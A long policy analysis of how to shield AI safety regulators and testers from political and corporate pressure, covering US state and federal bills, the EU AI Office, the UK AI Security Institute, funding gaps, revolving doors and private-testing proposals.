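California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. Only the attorney general can sue for violations, which carry penalties of up to $1 million each. Californians elect the attorney general separately from the governor for a four-year term, and the governor cannot cut that term short over an unwelcome lawsuit.

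The attorney general's staff do not share that tenure. But California's labour code prohibits employers, including the state, from retaliating against employees who refuse to take part in breaking a law or regulation. A state lawyer could therefore refuse an order to destroy an incident report. The lawyer could not use this right to stop the attorney general from dropping a weak or unpopular case, because prosecutors generally have discretion over which cases to bring.

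An election also exposes an attorney general to a different kind of pressure. AI companies and their investors can give to campaigns, and an attorney general who hopes to become governor may not want to anger a large employer. But an attorney general may also sue a company mainly because it is unpopular.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, splits oversight between the Department of Financial Services and the attorney general. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office within the department to assess large developers and publish yearly reports. The governor appoints the head of the department with the state senate's consent. The attorney general, who is elected separately, can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the governor's staff persuaded the department to ignore a missing report, the attorney general could still sue if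 someone told her about it.

The Illinois legislature passed a frontier safety bill shortly before a federal proposal appeared in June, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Crowell & Moring lists the Illinois bill among the new state laws and notes that it requires safety audits. Illinois also elects its attorney general separately, so a case brought by that office would have similar protection from the governor.

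### Federal bills

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would establish CAISSI in law under its earlier name. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have the commerce secretary establish the centre within 60 days and appoint a director within another three months. The clause on the director requires only this appointment and sets no term, qualifications or grounds for dismissal.

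The director's listed duties are mostly to evaluate models and develop voluntary standards, but they also include working with industry to make AI systems more reliable. A statute would still help because the commerce secretary could not abolish a centre that Congress had required, though the secretary could keep replacing its director.

The draft would also block state laws on developing frontier models for three years, according to American Action Forum. States could still enforce consumer protection and other general laws. But Congress would suspend state rules on testing and releasing models, which independently elected officials can enforce, while leaving the centre's director without protection from dismissal.

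On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill based on one part of the draft. The bill would require audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill before two House committees, and Congress was still considering it in late October.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and grant and revoke the licences of the private auditors that assess the largest developers. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, and the appointment clause provides no protected tenure.

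That is a missed opportunity, because Congress may still be able to limit the removal of an under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints and supervises. Such an official would probably count as an inferior officer. The government would no doubt challenge a for-cause rule, but Congress would have a better argument for protecting the under secretary than for protecting the head of an independent commission.

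The bill sets stricter independence rules for the auditors than for the under secretary. An applicant for an auditor's licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the under secretary must revoke the licence if a later change compromises that independence. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the auditors remained independent. The clauses on the under secretary's appointment and rulemaking contain no similar test, although general federal conflict-of-interest rules would apply.

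One way to help a company would be to press the under secretary to raise the thresholds that determine which developers the rules cover. The bill's strictest tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The under secretary may raise these amounts but not lower them. Raising the revenue threshold to $7 billion, for example, would remove a developer with $6 billion in revenue from that tier.

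The under secretary would have to propose the change, take public comments and publish reasons, which would make it harder to do quietly. The new threshold could not take effect for at least 180 days. These steps resemble the Australian rule on general directions, except that nobody would have to disclose who asked for the change.

The other way is to remove a strict auditor. The under secretary must revoke a licence if new technology has made the auditor's methods obsolete, and experts may disagree about when that has happened. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on licences, but the under secretary decides. A record of outside contacts would be more useful here than in rulemaking, because a licence concerns one firm and the pressure may come by telephone.

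An earlier Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further and make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The programme would be inside the Department of Energy, whose secretary the president can dismiss. Compulsory testing would give the testers more influence over companies, but also give companies and politicians more reason to interfere with the results.

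### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office in 2024 within its department for digital policy. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, gives the powers over general-purpose models to the Commission, which exercises them through the office. The office's head therefore works within the Commission's hierarchy, and the commissioners are responsible for major decisions.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and seek access to its source code. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change them. Companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so someone who wanted to help a company would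 ask the office to drop or delay an inquiry.

Article 70 of the Act requires national AI authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". These authorities mostly supervise particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. The AI Office supervises the most capable models, and the Act contains no equivalent article giving it a specific duty of independence.

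The difference exists because the EU treaties already forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and no national government can dismiss them. This protection can work, as it did in the Siemens–Alstom merger case.

The treaties protect the Commission from outside pressure, but the AI Office is part of the Commission and may come under pressure from within it. The Commission also wants to build up Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where many of the largest developers are based. A commissioner may sincerely think it is a bad time to fine a developer. Japan's old nuclear regulator was also part of a ministry that promoted the industry, but being in a similar position does not by itself show that the AI Office will be lenient.

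The EU AI Act has stricter independence rules for outside scientists. It sets up a panel of independent experts who can warn the AI Office that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. When they advise the office, the experts may not seek or take instructions from anyone. They can send a warning that the Commission finds inconvenient, but they cannot make the Commission act on it.

The office's employees have better protection than its place in the Commission suggests. Article 21a of the EU's staff regulations applies when an official thinks an order is irregular or likely to cause serious difficulties:

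1. The official tells the immediate superior, who must reply in writing if the official raised the concern in writing.
2. If the superior confirms the order and the official finds the reply unreasonable, the official refers it in writing to the next superior.
3. If that person confirms it in writing, the official must obey, unless the order is manifestly illegal or breaches "the relevant safety standards".

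The official must not suffer for raising the concern. In urgent cases, the immediate superior can require the official to obey at once, with the same two exceptions, but must put the order in writing if the official asks.

This procedure combines a written-directive rule with a limited right to refuse, and it also covers contract staff the AI Office has recruited as technical specialists. If a commissioner's adviser tells an official to close an inquiry into a model that performed badly in an evaluation, the official can force a superior to put the order in writing. Refusing the order would be harder, because the Commission has discretion over which cases to pursue and an order to close one is rarely manifestly illegal. It is also unclear whether the exception for safety standards covers the evaluation of an AI model.

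Tenure protects officials less than the written procedure does. The Commission can dismiss permanent officials only on limited grounds, but it can transfer them to other work, so an official who objects to closing the inquiry may keep a job at the Commission but be taken off the case. The Commission can also retire senior officials early "in the interests of the service", and specialists on contracts may worry about renewal.

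### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff answer to the secretary of state through the department's senior officials. No statute gives it the power to demand a model, delay a release or fine a company.

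Ministers can therefore set the institute's priorities without infringing any legal independence. When the government renamed the institute, it announced a stronger focus on security and crime and said the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. This was a public decision about general policy. A private request to soften the findings on one company's model would be a harder problem, and the institute's legal form does little to prevent that.

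Ministerial directions cover only spending, so the tester would have to rely on the Civil Service Code. It requires officials to set out facts truthfully and not to ignore inconvenient ones, so an instruction to falsify a result would conflict with the Code. An official can complain within the department and then to the independent Civil Service Commission, which can investigate and make recommendations.

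However, if the complaint procedures do not settle the matter and the official still cannot carry out the instruction, the Code requires the official to resign rather than stay in the job and refuse. A conscientious tester could leave with a clear record, but the institute would lose the person who best understood why the model had failed.

Companies can also put pressure on the institute, because it depends on agreements with them for early access to their models. A company that dislikes a finding could share less information about its next model, or share it too late for a proper test. A director with secure tenure would still face this problem. Parliament could solve it by giving the institute a legal right to access, with penalties for companies that refuse. But the institute's decisions would then matter more to companies and ministers, so its staff would need stronger protection.

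## Whether the resources of AI companies call for stronger safeguards

The companies that build frontier AI are far richer than the public bodies that test it. One argument treats this as a reason to give the testers stronger protection. It has five premises:

1. AI companies have far more money and expertise than their overseers.
2. They can turn those resources into influence over policy.
3. Some of that influence reaches the regulator through ministers or the president.
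4. Protected tenure, written directives and a right to refuse block that route.
5. The protection is worth the political control that elected governments lose.

AI companies do have more money than their regulators, and a 2025 merger case suggests that a company can influence an enforcement body through that body's political superiors. But much of the influence that money buys is gained in other ways, which tenure, written directives and the right to refuse don't prevent.

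### Two hours of revenue

CAISSI, then still called CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the wording as "up to" $10 million, so the figure is a maximum. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to the congressional committees that set budgets, lists the sum alongside $1.85 billion for the whole of NIST, the centre's parent agency, which makes the centre's share about half of one per cent.

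OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does not publish audited accounts. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the company takes in about $4.6 million an hour:

$10 million ÷ $4.6 million an hour ≈ 2.2 hours

At the $20 billion rate OpenAI's finance chief gave for 2025, the answer is 4.4 hours. At the $70 billion rate Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, it is 75 minutes. All three revenue figures are unaudited. They also overstate what the company can spare, because OpenAI has been spending more than it earns and relies on investors for the rest.

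A bigger budget would only slightly narrow the gap in resources between the centre and AI companies. FedScoop reports that a House committee unanimously advanced a bill, H.R. 9363, that would give the centre $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, which OpenAI would earn in 22 hours.

When a regulator is hiring, the pay it offers matters more than its total budget. The general US federal pay scale has a maximum just under $200,000. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay that year averaged about $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees. The EU's AI Office has about 125 staff, and only some of them work on the most capable models.

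The government has some advantages in expertise too. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (2026) says that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise that no private company can replicate. The government may know more than a company about who would misuse a model, even though the company knows more about how the model works.

AI companies' spending on politics started low but is growing. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta reported more than $26 million. Campaign funding is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

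### Banks, drug companies and nuclear plants

Other regulators also oversee companies much richer than themselves. The table shows the same calculation for three of these regulators, using round figures and one large company in each industry.

| Overseer | Annual budget | Company and annual revenue | Time the company takes to earn that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | $10 million | OpenAI, $40 billion (unaudited) | 2.2 hours |
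| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | OpenAI, $40 billion (unaudited) | 18 hours |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks | About $1.2 billion | JPMorgan Chase, $178 billion | 2.5 days |
| Drug programme of the Food and Drug Administration | About $2.3 billion | Pfizer, $64 billion | 13 days |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $950 million | Constellation Energy, $24 billion | 14 days |

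The comparison is somewhat unfair to the US centre, which tests models but does not issue licences, and which deals with only a handful of developers, while the bank supervisor oversees about a thousand banks. Still, the centre would need about $270 million a year to be as well funded relative to OpenAI as the bank supervisor is relative to JPMorgan.

AI companies do not lobby unusually heavily. The pharmaceutical and health products industry spent more than $380 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and the Food and Drug Administration still rejects drugs. Older regulators have the legal power to get information from companies. A drug company must submit its trial results in a set format, and the agency can refuse to consider an incomplete application. Inspectors work full-time inside nuclear plants and the largest banks. These regulators also use methods agreed over decades, while researchers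 still disagree about how to test an AI agent. AI is therefore unusual mainly because its overseers have so little money and legal power, and Congress could increase both without changing anyone's tenure.

An AI regulator could raise the money from the companies it oversees, as the three US regulators in the table, for banking, drugs and nuclear power, do for much or most of their funding. A levy of 0.25% on one AI developer's revenue of $40 billion would raise $100 million. But negotiating fees regularly, as happens every five years with drug fees, gives the industry another chance to bargain with its regulator, so a statute should fix the formula.

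### What the money buys

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of industry influence on US AI policy, defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, lobbying that leads to a good law is not capture, nor is a bad law that industry did not influence.

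They carried out 17 interviews with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each of them a table of ways in which companies influence policy, invited additions, and asked which mattered most in AI. The six they named most often were:

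- **Agenda-setting** (15 interviews), or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider.
- **Advocacy** (13), such as lobbying.
- **Academic capture** (10), or influence over researchers who then influence policy.
- **Information management** (9), or controlling what policymakers get to know.
- **Status** (7), where officials defer to people from prestigious companies.
- **Media capture** (7), or influence over news coverage.

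Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, although in the classic theory of capture, large firms seek strict rules that keep out competitors.

These are informed opinions, and the table may have prompted some of them. The numbers are counts of interviews, not measures of how well each method works. The experts also talked much more about the content of policy than about its enforcement. This limits how far the study supports stronger safeguards for officials, because a company that has already obtained a weak law has little need to pressure the official who enforces it.

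OpenAI's blueprint may be an example of agenda-setting. The company published it on 2 June 2026, one day after a White House executive order on frontier AI and in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observes that a developer was offering a complete framework when Washington was looking for one. Officials given a ready-made text may spend their time amending it instead of writing their own, although offering a proposal is a normal part of politics and this one may contain good ideas.

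Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* that AI companies' influence over regulation threatens the rule of law. They analysed news articles published around large international AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is useful for finding attempts at influence, but it doesn't reliably show how often they succeed, because reporters rarely write about failed lobbying.

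*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined one official channel to regulators, using 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At the same length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material. Companies were also not reliably more likely than others to cite their own work, although 38 organisations of various kinds made half of all self-citations.

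The result counts against the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators. Companies may still have influence, since a company that can get a private meeting has less need of public comments. Tran and colleagues add that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

Companies also want different things, so their spending partly cancels out. Leading the Future and Anthropic, for example, fund groups that support opposing kinds of candidate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from many other interests whose business AI threatens, including lawyers, universities, health care and the media. This is a fair reason to record every outside contact, whoever makes it.

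### The HPE–Juniper settlement

In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks, a rival maker of networking equipment, for about $14 billion. The US Justice Department sued a year later to stop the deal, arguing that HPE and Cisco would together control more than 70% of the US market for wireless networks in large organisations. In late June 2025, less than two weeks before the trial, the department settled. HPE agreed to sell a smaller networking business and license some of Juniper's software to competitors, and the merger went ahead.

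A month later the department dismissed Roger Alford and William Rinner, senior deputies to Gail Slater, the head of its antitrust division. Both men had been involved in the dispute over the settlement.

In a speech in August 2025, Alford said that lobbyists with political connections had bypassed the antitrust division and gone to the attorney general's office, where officials had overruled the division to favour them. He accused the attorney general's chief of staff, Chad Mizelle, of basing decisions on who was asking, and he urged the court to examine how the settlement came about.

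The department rejected this and maintained that it had settled on the merits. Mizelle argued that a stronger American competitor to the Chinese company Huawei served national security. Press reports gave insubordination as the reason for the dismissals, and a department spokesperson accused Alford of self-promotion. HPE also defended the settlement.

Both accounts are plausible. A department can lawfully settle a case its specialists want to fight, and its leaders may give foreign policy more weight than the specialists do. If Alford is right, though, the company used the route described in the third premise, from lobbyist to political superior to enforcement body. One case cannot show how common this is, and neither company develops frontier models.

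AI companies and their leaders also have access to the top of government, though they do not control it. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a group that supports President Trump. The donation does not prove that anyone received a favour, and in 2026 the administration acted against the apparent wishes of some developers by restricting access to Anthropic's models. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes the June order as a notable departure from the administration's earlier preference for deregulation.

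Some of the safeguards would have helped more than others in the HPE case. Alford and Rinner held political posts, so the government could dismiss them at will. Protected tenure might have kept them in office, but the attorney general could still have settled over their objections. A right to refuse would not have covered a lawful settlement. A written-directive rule looks most useful, because it would have put the order to settle and the reasons for it on file before the dispute became personal.

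US law already has a similar rule for companies that settle antitrust cases with the government. Under the Tunney Act, a court must decide whether the settlement is in the public interest, and the company must disclose its contacts with officials about it, except talks between its lawyers in the case and the Justice Department. In November 2025 Casey Pitts, the judge reviewing the HPE settlement, allowed a group of state attorneys general to take part. An AI statute could likewise require a developer whose model failed a test to list everyone it had contacted about the result, and allow a court to look at the list before the release went ahead.

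### Jobs, information and lawsuits

Even if the three safeguards stopped all pressure from ministers, an AI company could still offer a job to the official who tests its models. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, stepped down soon after Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments", according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). There is no sign that she favoured the company while in office, and people with her experience are useful in industry. But staff working under her successors can see that their careers may lead to similar jobs, and they may avoid offending a possible future employer even before it has offered them anything.

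The company also decides what the testers see, and secure tenure does not help an official test a model that arrives late or with its filters switched on. A legal right of access should give the regulator the same access as the company's own testers and a minimum testing period that starts only when that access is complete. If the company needs clearance before release, any delay in giving access then harms the company rather than the public. The regulator would also need enough computing power to run its own tests without borrowing from the company it is checking.

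AI companies can also challenge regulation in court. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Companies that will sue over a summary would very likely sue over a refusal to clear a model. If such a case cost each side $5 million, that would be half of the US testing centre's annual allocation and a little over an hour of OpenAI's revenue.

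Justice Department lawyers represent most federal agencies in court, which saves the agencies money but gives the executive another way to influence them. Even if the head of an AI regulator refused every instruction to clear a model, the department could settle the company's lawsuit on terms that cleared the model. Congress can let an agency conduct its own cases, as it has done to varying degrees for some financial and competition regulators, and this power could be as valuable to an AI regulator as tenure.

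### A model bill with staffing rules

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, drafted a bill that addresses several of these problems. Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) presents it as the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and developers would need its permits to train or deploy the most dangerous systems. Congress has not passed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *RTFB* (2024), went through the bill section by section. Its rules for the agency's staff include the following:

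- Nobody may hold a senior post who has worked at a frontier AI laboratory in the past three years.
- Senior officials may not own shares in AI companies.
- They may not lobby for three years after leaving, and may accept only "reasonable compensation" in that time.
- The agency may hire faster than usual and pay 150% of normal base pay in many posts.
- A Deputy Administrator for Public Interest can legally challenge the head of the agency for being too lenient.

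The ban on hiring recent laboratory staff has the most serious drawback of these rules, because knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly. Someone who left a laboratory three years ago has never worked on the current models. Mowshowitz worries about staff moving between regulators and industry, but also worries that these rules are too harsh. A narrower rule would let recent employees join if they sold their shares and stayed out of cases involving their former employer. That works less well for AI than for banking, because when there are only four or five developers, nearly every case involves the former employer or one of its direct competitors.

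The limits on later work go further than current federal law, which generally bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year. In the incentive model, a job offer worth 5 units raises a protected official's incentives to comply to 10 units, with 8 units against, so the official gives in. If a cooling-off period halves the value of the offer, the incentives to comply fall to 7.5 units and the official refuses again.

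Higher pay makes an outside job less tempting, but it also gives an official more to lose from being dismissed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it lowers the value of the outside job from 5 to 3 and raises the loss from dismissal from 50 to 60. For the protected official, who has a 10% chance of dismissal, the total falls from 10 to 9, which is still more than 8. For an official without tenure, who has a 40% chance of dismissal, it rises from 25 to 27. Better pay therefore makes an unprotected official easier for a minister to frighten, so a regulator should raise pay and strengthen tenure together. Even at 150% of current pay, someone on $160,000 would get $240,000, a fraction of what a laboratory pays, so the regulator would still depend on people who wanted the job for other reasons.

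Companies already have lawyers to challenge a refusal, but usually nobody has a right to challenge an approval, because the people it may harm do not know about it yet. The bill's public-interest deputy could challenge approvals if they had access to the file. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments Mowshowitz published, praised the idea but noted that confidentiality rules could stop the deputy from acting. The deputy would also need protected tenure, since they are supposed to challenge their own boss.

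Under the bill, panels of three officials, drawn at random, would also decide on permits within 60 days. Until the draw, neither the company nor the minister's office would know which officials to pressure. But the head of the agency, a presidential appointee, would appoint the pool of officials for the draw.

The Center for AI Policy (2025) published a revised version, the Responsible AI Act, which exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. Private auditors would first check a developer's precautions. A Frontier AI Administration would then review the audits and could demand more before issuing a permit. The announcement does not mention staffing rules for the agency. The change would shift much of the technical judgement to the auditors, along with much of the risk from job offers and shareholdings.

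Some critics thought the 2024 bill gave the agency too much protection. Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, called it the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career. He objected to provisions letting urgent rules take effect before the usual waiting period ended and letting the agency reissue a rule that Congress had rejected if it changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20%. Mowshowitz supported much of the bill but agreed that the 20% provision should be removed. The staffing rules do not depend on these provisions, so a legislature can bar a regulator from owning AI shares and still keep the power to overturn its decisions.

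### Whether independence makes capture easier

The most serious objection to stronger safeguards is that they may block ministers' influence on a regulator but not companies' influence. Ministers sometimes interfere on behalf of voters who think the regulator is too friendly to industry. If the law prevents this, the regulator will no longer need anyone's approval, but it will still depend on industry for information, and companies will still influence it every day through their engineers, data and job offers.

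Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, gives reasons to expect large companies to influence AI rules in their favour. A large company gains a lot from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses only a little, so the company works much harder to get it. Regulators also lack the detailed, fast-changing knowledge that AI rules require, and they turn to the industry's experts for it. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general law, such as negligence, fraud and contract law, which courts apply to everyone.

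His account of the incentives is convincing, but it applies as much to elected politicians, who need campaign money and know even less about AI than regulators do. A company that wins over one president can reach every agency the president controls, whereas it would have to win over several independent bodies one by one. The statistical studies of independence do not show which risk is greater, because they measure distance from politicians and not from firms.

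Leaving AI to general law also has a drawback. Courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, and the side with more money can afford more litigation. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that industry uses the fear of capture to argue against regulation. Wei and colleagues likewise question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when it suits them. The fear may still be justified, but most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared that capture would produce weak rules or none at all, and opposing regulation for fear of capture could have the same result.

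The objection is strongest against long and secure tenure for a single head with few outside checks. It is weak against a rule requiring written directives, which doesn't reduce the minister's power but makes its use visible. A right to refuse illegal orders also doesn't affect the minister's control over policy. As in Australia, a minister can still be allowed to order an investigation if they think a regulator has become too close to industry.

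### When the executive knows something the regulator does not

National security gives the executive a better claim to intervene. The president may have intelligence that a hostile government is about to steal a model, or that criminals are using one to attack hospitals. An independent regulator may not have clearance to see the evidence, and a court would take too long. Delay can also be dangerous. If an enemy already has a capable hacking tool, the people who defend power grids may need a similar model at once to find weaknesses in their own systems, even if the model has failed a test designed for public release.

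The same claim can hide a favour to a company. In the HPE case, the Justice Department justified a settlement by citing competition with Huawei, while critics attributed it to lobbying, and outsiders could not easily tell which was true. Secrecy makes such favours harder to detect. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that in early August the administration finalised a framework for frontier models but did not publish it. The centre is a critic of the administration, and there may be good security reasons for withholding parts of the text. But if a developer with friends in the White House got easier treatment under an unpublished framework, outsiders could not compare its treatment with that of other developers.

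A legislature can set different rules for stopping a release than for permitting one. It could let the executive delay a release on security grounds for a short, fixed period, provided the order is in writing and copied to a committee of legislators with clearance. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would similarly let the president suspend permits or halt AI work in an emergency for up to a year. Any extension would need Congress's agreement. A year is long enough to ruin a small developer, so a renewable period of a few weeks would be safer.

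The executive should have less freedom to push a model onto the market after it has failed a test. If defenders need the model urgently, a written order could allow named organisations to use it for a limited time, with the test result attached. The public release would still wait for the regulator's approval. A president could still abuse this power by describing a favourite company's customers as essential defenders, but the order would have to name them, and the cleared committee could ask why a particular company was on the list.

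## Placing safety testing outside government

Tenure, written directives and a right to refuse protect people who work for a public body. Some writers would rather move the safety test out of government, so that no minister employs the person who runs it. An outside organisation would measure what a model can do, and politicians would decide how to respond.

### Freedman's argument

Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, made this case within days of *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the president dismiss the heads of most federal enforcement bodies at will. His argument has five premises:

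1. Protected tenure never made officials truly independent, because presidents could still reward or punish them in other ways.
2. *Slaughter* has ended it, and no cleverer design for a federal agency will bring it back.
3. AI governance is two jobs: measuring how dangerous a model is, and deciding what to do about it.
4. Private testers can keep the measuring away from politics if they compete for the work and lose their accreditation when they lose their independence.
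5. If Congress, the states and the public can all act on the same findings, no single office can bury them.

He concludes that the law should "insulate the facts" and leave the decisions to elected and accountable institutions. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) similarly prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

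Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and that *SB 813* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) names as the source of California's bill on the subject. He overstates how far the states have gone when he writes that Connecticut and Virginia have passed bills establishing independent verification. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Connecticut's law starts a pilot with up to five organisations, and Virginia's only orders a study of whether the idea would work.

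Protected tenure was more useful than Freedman allows. Hanretty and Koop found that European agencies with more legal protection were more independent in practice, though the effect was modest. *Slaughter* also leaves American states and other countries free to protect tenure. Freedman's case for separating measurement from decision is stronger, because winning an election gives a minister no authority over what a test found. But somebody must still choose which dangers to test for and how hard to push the model, and those choices can determine whether testers find a problem such as deception.

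His design would also leave the private testers reporting to a politically exposed body, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI). Its director has no protected tenure, and it stopped publishing its safety reports in 2026.

### An industry-funded body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that regulates securities brokers in the United States, and those brokers fund it. It writes rules for them, examines their business and punishes violations. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can approve, change or veto its rules.

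Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI on 14 July 2026. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes how it would work:

1. The United States sets up a standards body under federal oversight. Its board includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and most of its money comes from industry.
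2. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model.
3. Companies voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release.
4. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. At first it consults the companies on the tests. Later it writes its own and keeps them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass.
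5. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass before a company can deploy it in the US market.

Hassabis wanted the body to open before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, the journalist Martin Peers lists the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft among those who praised the idea. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted something stronger, a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

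The White House considered the proposal but did not adopt it. Within three days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan modeled on FINRA, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations. By late September the plan had stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that a draft executive order had not won enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then planned to set up their own body, without government oversight, by early 2027. OpenAI had already confirmed that it was working on one with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The launch was still unconfirmed in early December. By then Hassabis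 had stopped running Google's AI work and was DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

The government settled for the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

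Letting each company hire its own auditor falls far short of requiring all companies to get approval from the same tester before release. Amodei seems to agree that more is needed. El Balad's *أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك" تدعوان إلى وضع ضوابط لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* quotes him in Arabic as saying that only a law can make every company comply.

### Private testers that compete

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed another design in 2019, called regulatory markets. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government then checks the results and revokes the licences of regulators that fail to achieve what it required.

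Competition is supposed to produce better and cheaper methods than a ministry would. But without that final check, developers could choose the most lenient regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would make the scheme voluntary and offer companies protection from some lawsuits if they join.

California passed a much weaker version. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it the first framework of its kind in the country. A January draft would have created a state commission. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency instead:

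1. By 1 January 2028, the agency publishes criteria for "independent verification organizations". It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.
2. An organisation applies, setting out its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it would use.
3. The agency decides whether to designate it, considering its expertise, its conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses.
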